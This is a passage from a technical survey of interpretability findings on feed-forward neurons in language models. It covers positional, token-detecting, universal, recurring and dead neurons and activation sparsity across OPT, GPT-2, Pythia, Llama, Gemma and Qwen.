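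Absolute position does reach rotary models. If a head's scores depend only on distance, its attention weight from position i to position j is

exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i

where Z_i is the sum of exp(f(d)) over all distances d from 0 to i. The top depends only on distance, but Z_i has more terms at later positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify this as one source of absolute position. Another is the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector is the same in every text that starts with the same marker, and later positions can use it as a fixed reference.

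The researchers measured how much better absolute positions and distance together predict a head's attention scores than distance alone does. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding absolute positions explained a further 30% of the variance for the first five positions, 8% for the next seven and 3% for the 13 after that. From position 25 onwards, it explained less than 2%. A rotary model evidently has a usable signal of absolute position at the start of a text and little after that. The researchers separated the two sources by running the models without the causal mask they were trained with, which may have changed the models' behaviour in other ways.

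Feed-forward layers respond to this signal. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the start marker from texts and ran them through Llama models. Within two blocks, the first position still had an unusually long vector that pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the token was. They explain this by averaging. If every token's contribution to attention has length 1 and a common component of size α, the expected squared length of a head's output is

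α² + (1 − α²) · Σ p_i²

where the p_i are the attention weights. At the first position there is only one weight, equal to 1, so the output is as long as it can be. At later positions the weights are spread over several tokens, and the differences between the tokens partly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first attention layer's output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second, 0.63 at the 17th and 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward layers then amplify this small difference.

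These layers do much the same job as the OPT neurons that are active only at the first few positions, although Peng and colleagues do not report how many neurons are involved. If the averaging account is right, a model should fail to distinguish the first position from the others when every token in a text is the same, because averaging then changes nothing. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rotary models do have trouble telling the first token from repeated ones. The largest GPT-2 model, which uses learned position vectors, keeps its attention sink at the first position even when the tokens are all the same.

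It is unclear how much the attention sink at the first position depends on the start marker. Peng and colleagues found that removing the marker from texts lowered the share of heads with this sink only from 90% to 79% in Llama-3.2-1B, but from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B. Ruscio and colleagues, however, report that replacing the marker with an uncommon token did suppress the sink in Llama-3.2-1B. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to the 16th position in three models and found sinks both there and at the first position, so the marker and the position probably both contribute. The same ambiguity affects OPT because its texts always start with the same marker. A neuron that is active at the first five positions could be responding to their position vectors, or to a trace of the marker that attention has copied there and that fades as the text goes on.

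### The case against key-value memories

Voita and colleagues use positional neurons to argue against the key-value account of feed-forward layers. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a feed-forward layer is a key-value memory, each neuron's input weights (the key) match a textual pattern, and its output weights (the value) amount to a set of predictions.
2. The activity of strong positional neurons depends on position, regardless of the text.
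3. The output weights of these neurons do not seem to amount to meaningful predictions.
4. Feed-forward layers therefore also do something that the key-value view does not describe.

The second premise is the best supported. If a neuron's activation frequency is exactly 0 or 1 over a long range of positions in three very different kinds of text, the words there cannot be affecting whether it activates. The premise holds only for the strong patterns, though. A neuron that is silent before position 500 and detects words after it fits the key-value view well enough, with position as an extra condition.

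Strong positional neurons are counterexamples to the claim by Mor Geva and colleagues that keys correspond to patterns in the training text. The key-value view can still accommodate these neurons if a position counts as a key, since the position vector is part of the neuron's input and the neuron matches it exactly as another neuron matches the embedding of "weather". But every feed-forward neuron has input weights that match something and output weights that it adds to the residual stream, so on this broader reading the view could not be wrong.

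The third premise is weaker. Voita and colleagues say only that the values "do not seem to encode meaningful distributions", and they show no projections for positional neurons, though they do for token detectors. Vocabulary projection is also a poor guide to what early neurons do. A list of unrelated tokens could mean that the neuron writes a position signal for later layers to use, which would support the argument. It could also mean that projection fails to reveal what the neuron does. Switching off the ten neurons in the 125M model and recording which predictions change would help distinguish these explanations.

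Ten neurons are only 0.3% of the 3,072 in that layer, and Voita and colleagues accept that the key-value view is right for some other neurons, including token detectors. Their argument refutes the claim that all feed-forward neurons are memories of text, but it does not show whether most of them are.

### Does less explicit position coding help?

Voita and colleagues connect the loss of oscillatory neurons in large models with Kazemnejad and colleagues' (2023) finding that absolute position encoding harms length generalization, the ability to solve reasoning problems longer than those seen in training. They note that stronger models "tend to abstract away from absolute position" although all OPT models have position vectors. Large models may generalize better because they encode position less explicitly, but these results do not establish this.

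The OPT results don't support that step. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared models of the same size with different encodings, so the encoding could be the cause. The OPT models all use the same encoding but differ in size and in everything that changes with size. Voita and colleagues also did not measure generalization, and OPT cannot generalize beyond its training length because it has no vector for position 2,049.

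The OPT models also differ in how many updates they were trained for. Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller models with smaller batches, so one pass through 180 billion tokens took more updates: about 360,000 for the 125M model (0.5 million tokens per batch), 180,000 for the 1.3B and 2.7B models (1 million), 90,000 for the 66B model (2 million) and 45,000 for the 13B and 30B models (4 million). In the retrained 125M model, oscillatory neurons appeared some time between 150,000 and 300,000 updates. The OPT models that have these neurons were trained for more than 150,000 updates, while those that lack them were trained for fewer than 100,000.

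This could be a coincidence. The retrained model was trained on different data, and a larger model may need a different number of updates to learn the same thing. But large OPT models may lack oscillatory neurons because their training stopped too early, and in that case the pattern is not evidence of how capable models treat position. Training two models of different sizes for the same large number of updates would show whether model size or training length explains the pattern.

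The perplexities that Haviv and colleagues report are consistent with the OPT trend but do not establish its cause. The model without positional encoding had a perplexity 11% higher than the ALiBi model at 125M parameters but only 5% higher at 1.3B, so larger models apparently depend less on how they receive position. However, the gap between no encoding and learned position vectors was below 1% at every size. Explicit absolute position therefore hardly affected average predictions, even in the small models, where OPT's oscillatory neurons are most common.

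Absolute position can help on some tasks. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) trained models with one layer and one attention head to attend to a fixed position in the input, either 2 or 5. Models with absolute encodings learned this and still did it almost perfectly on inputs of 80 tokens, while models with relative encodings never learned it. Relative encoding suits tasks whose answer is a fixed distance away, which are far more common in language than tasks whose answer is at a fixed place. That would give a model of any size a reason to rely less on absolute position.

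A fairer test of the OPT models would place the same passage at different positions within the 2,048-token limit and measure how much each model's predictions change. If the larger models are less sensitive to position, one could then switch off the oscillatory neurons in a small model. Its sensitivity should fall if these neurons cause it. If it stays the same, the disappearance of these neurons in larger models accompanies the lower sensitivity but does not cause it.

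## Whether other model families show the same populations

Voita and colleagues studied only the OPT family and had one trained model of each size, so some of their findings may come from OPT's design, its training text or chance variation in one training run. Studies of GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen and other families help separate these possibilities, although none of them counts quite the same things.

### Limits of the OPT size comparison

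Two copies of the 13B model trained from different random starting weights would have somewhat different numbers of dead neurons and token detectors. With only one run per size, the difference can't be measured. It hardly affects trends across the whole family. The seven sizes other than 350M can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so chance alone would rarely make dead neurons more common at every increase in size. Run-to-run variation is a more serious concern for changes at a single size, such as the jump in trigram detectors at 30B.

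The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of depth and width, because the two grow together. Among the models with the usual normalization, only the 2.7B and 6.7B models have the same depth, 32 layers, so a difference between them can't come from depth. But Meta trained the 6.7B model with batches twice as large, and therefore for about half as many updates.

Every OPT model was also trained on the same mixture of mostly English text. If neurons in early layers are dead because a layer runs out of useful patterns to detect, a corpus with more languages or more code should leave fewer of them dead, but this can't be tested by comparing OPT models with each other.

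### Neurons that recur in retrained copies of GPT-2

In a 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues directly measured the effect of random starting weights using five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed. The researchers ran 100 million tokens from the Pile through the models and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in every copy.

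Their measure starts from the correlation between two neurons' values, which is 1 if the values rise and fall together across all tokens and 0 if they are unrelated. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most similar neuron in each of the other four. A high correlation alone isn't enough, because the best of 98,304 candidates may look similar by luck. They therefore also mixed the neurons of each layer at random and found the best match among the mixtures. The excess correlation of a neuron is

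excess = average over the four copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures has an excess of 0.6. The subtraction also tests whether single neurons are a sensible unit of analysis, because the mixtures would match as well as the neurons if the features of the text were spread over arbitrary directions.

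The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) met this threshold. Their matches were consistent across copies, with the best correlation in the most similar copy on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. The best match also tended to be at the same depth.

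Universal neurons look like detectors for something rare. Compared with other neurons in their layer, they have larger weights and a more negative bias, and they activate less often. Their inputs to the activation function are usually negative and occasionally very high, whereas those of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

### Word and position neurons in GPT-2

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests, such as whether the token contains a digit or is a particular word. Each test divides the tokens into two groups, and its score is the share of the variance in the neuron's values that this division explains:

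score = 1 − [(1 − β)·V₀ + β·V₁] / V

Here β is the share of tokens that meet the description, V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the neuron's values within and outside that group, and V is the variance over all tokens.

The most common type was the unigram neuron, which responds to one word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates. Some respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. There were universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

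Unigram neurons resemble OPT's token detectors, but a neuron can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on " title", which makes up one token in a thousand, and on other tokens its value is 0 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The word explains 97.5% of the variance, so the neuron scores very well on the GPT-2 test for unigram neurons. It fails the OPT test badly because it is active on about half of all tokens. Faint activity counts in full in the OPT test but barely affects the GPT-2 score.

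GPT-2 Medium has neurons specialised for a few tokens, while the 350M OPT model lacks them, although both models have 24 layers of 4,096 neurons and a width of 1,024. The shape of the 350M model is therefore evidently not what prevents them. Its unusual normalization and narrow embeddings are more likely causes, since GPT-2 Medium has neither.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to the previous token whatever the current one is. One is active if and only if the previous token contains a comma. These neurons are most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from zero, slightly later than the unigram neurons. The OPT study did not test for them, and its tests would usually miss them. A comma can precede thousands of different tokens, so neither five tokens nor 50 trigrams would account for 95% of the neuron's activations.

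To identify positional neurons in GPT-2, the researchers used the mutual-information score from the OPT study. The results were similar to those in OPT, with a variety of patterns in layers 0 to 2. Both families use learned position vectors, so this confirms the finding for a second family with the same kind of position encoding. OPT also has positional neurons in its later layers, but the GPT-2 study reports only the early group.

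It is surprising that position neurons recur across copies of GPT-2, because each copy starts with random position vectors and has to learn its own patterns. If two neurons switch on and off over the same cycle, but one runs a quarter of a cycle behind the other, their correlation is zero. To reach 0.5, they must line up to within an eighth of a cycle. Either the copies learn similar patterns, or each has neurons at so many phases that a close match always exists.

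All of these types come from a search among neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2, which favours some kinds of neuron over others. Every copy is trained on the same common words, so a word neuron is likely to have a counterpart in the other copies, whereas a neuron that responds to an arbitrary set of phrases would rarely have one. The most common types are therefore the most common only among the 1.3% of neurons that recur. The study also doesn't report how many unigram or position neurons each copy has, which would be needed to put a margin of error on the OPT counts.

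### From one family to four

Copies of one model share their architecture, tokenizer and training text. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur across model families with different architectures and training data. They compared Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

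One study paired models of similar size, such as OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B, and ran the same 10 million or so tokens of text through both. Because the two tokenizers split the text differently, the researchers cut it wherever both had a boundary and averaged each neuron's values within each piece. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.

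Two neurons from different models match if each is the other's closest counterpart. For example, if neurons A1 and A2 in one model are both most similar to B1 in the other, and B1 is most similar to A1, then A1 matches B1 and A2 has no match. When the researchers had results for three or more families, they kept only the neurons that matched in all of them.

The number of recurring neurons R followed a power law in the number of neurons N:

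R = c·N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The fit was close for every combination of families. Between the smallest and largest models, the number of neurons N rises from about 40 thousand to 2 million, a factor of 50. Over that range, the number of recurring neurons grows by a factor of 7 if the exponent is 0.5 and 15 if it is 0.7. The share of neurons that recur therefore falls to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest models.

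A method that picks the best match from a growing pool could produce such a trend by itself, but two controls suggest that it did not. Networks with random weights gave few matches and no consistent trend. The researchers also shuffled the text positions of one model, so that each neuron kept its range of values but those values no longer lined up with the same words. They found only 20 to 100 matches, again without a trend.

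The pairing of OPT-350M with Pythia-410M is one of the six points on the OPT–Pythia curve, which lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. OPT-350M therefore seems to share about as many neurons with Pythia as its size predicts, even though it has no dead neurons or token specialists. Whatever removed those two populations did not remove the neurons it shares with other families.

### Why the shared neurons grow slowly

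Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by a shortage of neurons. Every network has more features to represent than neurons, so the most valuable features each get their own neuron and the rest share neurons. The same features are valuable in networks trained on similar text, so their single-feature neurons match. Their shared neurons mix features differently in each network.

Suppose that the value of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and let s_r measure how cleanly one neuron isolates that feature. The network chooses the s_r to maximise

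Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

The logarithm means that each further improvement to an already clean neuron is worth less, and the limit means that the total amount of isolation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives

1 + s_r = (r₀ / r)^β

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out. Adding up the s_r shows that the total grows as r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to match across models grows at the same rate. If β is 2, doubling the number of recurring neurons takes four times as many neurons in total.

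The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Because the researchers do not measure β independently, their model would fit any power law with an exponent below 1, so the good fit is little evidence for it. A second, more informative prediction is that as a network grows, the top features should get cleaner neurons, while the average neuron without a match should become more mixed.

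The researchers measured the excess kurtosis of each neuron's vocabulary projection, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens have values far from the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, it rose with model size for the recurring neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

The recurring neurons also became more specialised in the text they respond to. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages were code and mathematics, relative to their share of the text. All the Pythia models learned from the same mixture and the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

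Dravid and colleagues assume that models of every size have more features than neurons. This conflicts with Voita and colleagues' explanation for dead neurons, which is that early layers have more neurons than patterns to detect. Both could be right about different parts of a network, because the power law concerns all the layers together. A layer can also have more features than neurons and still have dead neurons, if training has left those neurons stuck. But an account in which neurons are always scarce does not explain why 70% of the neurons in one layer of the 66B OPT model are dead.

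### Counts, shares and detectors

The power law does not confirm that larger models have more token detectors, because recurring neurons and token detectors are different populations. One recurring neuron in the middle of Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript code. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six languages, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It responds to a kind of text, so it would fail the OPT test for a token detector. Conversely, an OPT detector has no match if the closest neuron in the other family is more similar to a different detector.

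| Population | Number in larger models | Share of all neurons in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring neurons, four families | rises | falls |
| Token detectors, OPT | rises | not published |
| Dead neurons, OPT except 350M | rises | rises |
| Universal neurons, GPT-2 Small to Medium | falls, from about 1,530 to 1,253 | falls, from 4.2% to 1.3% |

Voita and colleagues give the number of detectors only for the 66B model, where 5,351 detectors are 0.23% of all neurons. The same share of the 125M model would be 84 detectors. If the number of detectors had grown with model size at the same rate as the number of recurring neurons, the 125M model would have between about 290 and 670. The published curves would probably show which estimate is closer, but the paper doesn't print the values behind them.

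Dead neurons contribute to the falling share in OPT because a neuron whose value is always zero has no variance, so it can't correlate with anything, yet it still counts towards N. Dead neurons can't be the whole explanation, because the number of recurring neurons also grew more slowly than the total when the researchers compared Pythia with GPT-2, neither of which uses ReLU.

The last row of the table appears to contradict the first, since GPT-2 Small has more universal neurons than the larger GPT-2 Medium. The matching rules may explain this. The GPT-2 count requires only that each neuron have a good match, so ten near-duplicates for the same word all count, whereas the rule of mutual closest counterparts would count at most one. Neurons in GPT-2 Small also have more near-duplicate weights than those in GPT-2 Medium, which would inflate its count. Something besides size also matters, because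 Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small but only 1.26% of them are universal. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the universal share may fall in larger models but call the question open.

Under the mutual rule, if several of OPT's token detectors respond to the same word, at most one of them can match a given neuron in Pythia. The number of recurring neurons is therefore closer to the number of features the models share than to the number of neurons that detect those features.

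### What "dead" means without exact zeros

Dead neurons are harder to look for in other families, because most don't use ReLU. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which multiplies a neuron's sum by the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve falls below that sum. Many recent models use Swish in the gate, which multiplies the sum by a similar S-shaped factor. Both functions get close to zero for very negative sums but never reach it.

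| Sum | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

A GELU neuron whose input sum stays below −5 adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is effectively dead. If the sum stays close to −1, the neuron's activation is still never positive, but it subtracts about a sixth of its output weights from the stream at every token. Activation frequency can't distinguish the two cases, because Gurnee and colleagues define it for GELU as the share of activations above zero, which is zero for both neurons.

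Gated neurons make the problem worse. If the gate's sum is −1 and the other factor is 10, the neuron's value is −2.7, so a neuron can write strongly even if its gate is negative on every token. Its value is exactly zero only when one of the two factors is, which almost never happens.

The choice of activation function may also affect how many neurons end up silent. A ReLU neuron with a negative sum gets no gradient, while a GELU neuron gets a small one. AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical recent size, so the weights of a nearly silent GELU neuron keep changing at a normal rate unless the gradient is vanishingly small, and the neuron has a chance to recover. On this reasoning, models without ReLU should have fewer permanently silent neurons, but none of these studies tests this with a controlled comparison.

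### Sparsity in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) asked which neuron values a model can do without, rather than which are zero. At each token, they kept the largest values until these made up a share p of the layer's total absolute value, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has six neurons with the values 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Their absolute values add up to 10. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps 5, −3 and 1, which add up to 9 in absolute value, and sets the other three to zero. The layer is then 50% sparse.

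The researchers lowered p step by step to find each model's critical sparsity, which is the largest share of values they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine question-answering and text-completion tasks. They tested three families with gated neurons (Google's Gemma3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5). The table gives the results for Gemma3, and its last column is the remaining share multiplied by the number of neurons in a layer.

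| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons kept per layer and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | about 3,400 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | about 4,200 |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | about 4,700 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | about 5,600 |

A layer of the 27B model has three times as many neurons as a layer of the 1B model, but needs only 1.6 times as many at each token. As with the recurring neurons, larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of the layer. The Llama models follow the same trend less steeply, from 44.4% at 1B to 51.9% at 8B.

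Critical sparsity depends on more than model size. Llama 3.1-8B tolerates less sparsity than Gemma3-4B, which is half its size. Instruction tuning raised critical sparsity from 74.1% to 84.1% for Gemma3-27B and from 51.9% to 62.0% for Llama 3.1-8B. Critical sparsity also varied by task.

This agrees with OPT in one respect, since alive neurons in the early layers of larger OPT models are active on a smaller share of tokens. But it doesn't show whether any neurons are dead. If every token needs a different quarter of a layer's neurons, the layer has a critical sparsity of 75% even though no neuron is dispensable. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found sparse activity without dead neurons in T5.

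Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little. Part of their evidence is that the effective rank of the neuron values, roughly the number of independent directions they use, was lower relative to the number of neurons in larger Gemma and Llama models. But having many neurons that duplicate one another would also lower the effective rank, so a low rank is not enough to show that many neurons are idle.

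Their procedure applies the same p to every layer and reports an average, which hides most of the differences between layers. They do report some results by layer for LLaDA-8B, which has the architecture of Llama3-8B but generates a whole passage at once and refines it over many steps. Its earliest and latest layers tolerated slightly more sparsity than its middle layers. In OPT, the unused neurons are only in the first half of the layers. The comparison is loose because LLaDA generates text differently and the measures differ.

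Unlike removing dead neurons, removing small values also harms the model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, set the smallest inputs to the weight matrices of Llama3-8B to zero, in both the attention and feed-forward layers. Perplexity rose from 6.75 to 6.88 when they removed 25% of the inputs, to 8.34 at 50% and to 11.62 at 60%. The model evidently uses the combined effect of many small values, so a neuron whose activation falls below a threshold can't be assumed to be dead.

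### The missing counts for recent models

None of these studies repeats the OPT counts of dead neurons, token detectors and positional neurons on Llama, Gemma or Qwen. The closest evidence outside OPT comes mostly from smaller or older models.

| Population | Closest evidence outside OPT | Why it is not the same count |
|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons | Wild and Anderson's six-layer ReLU model, with most unused neurons in the first layer | silence on one small batch |
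| Dead neurons | Dewulf and colleagues' 8.3B gated model, about 1% of neurons | weak activity counts as dead |
| Token detectors | Gurnee and colleagues' unigram neurons in GPT-2 Medium | different test and no total |
| Positional neurons | Gurnee and colleagues' position neurons in GPT-2 | learned position vectors, as in OPT |

The gated model has exactly as many neurons as OPT-6.7B, so the 1% found there suggests that large numbers of dead neurons may be specific to ReLU models. But the gated model also differs from OPT in training data, optimizer and position encoding, any of which could affect the result.

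The same tests could work on gated neurons with small changes. To find dead neurons, one could multiply each neuron's largest absolute activation over 20 million tokens by the length of its output weight vector, then compare the result with the length of the residual stream. A neuron that never changes the stream by more than a tiny fraction of its length would count as dead. The variance score that the GPT-2 study used for token detectors does not depend on a zero point.

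The variance score would also work for positions if tokens were grouped by position instead of split into two groups. With 2,048 positions and 5 million tokens, a neuron unaffected by position would score about 0.04% by chance, so even a weak dependence would be visible.

A count of dead, n-gram and positional neurons in other model families would probably differ most from OPT's for positional neurons. Models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, should have neurons that mark the start of a text but no oscillatory ones.
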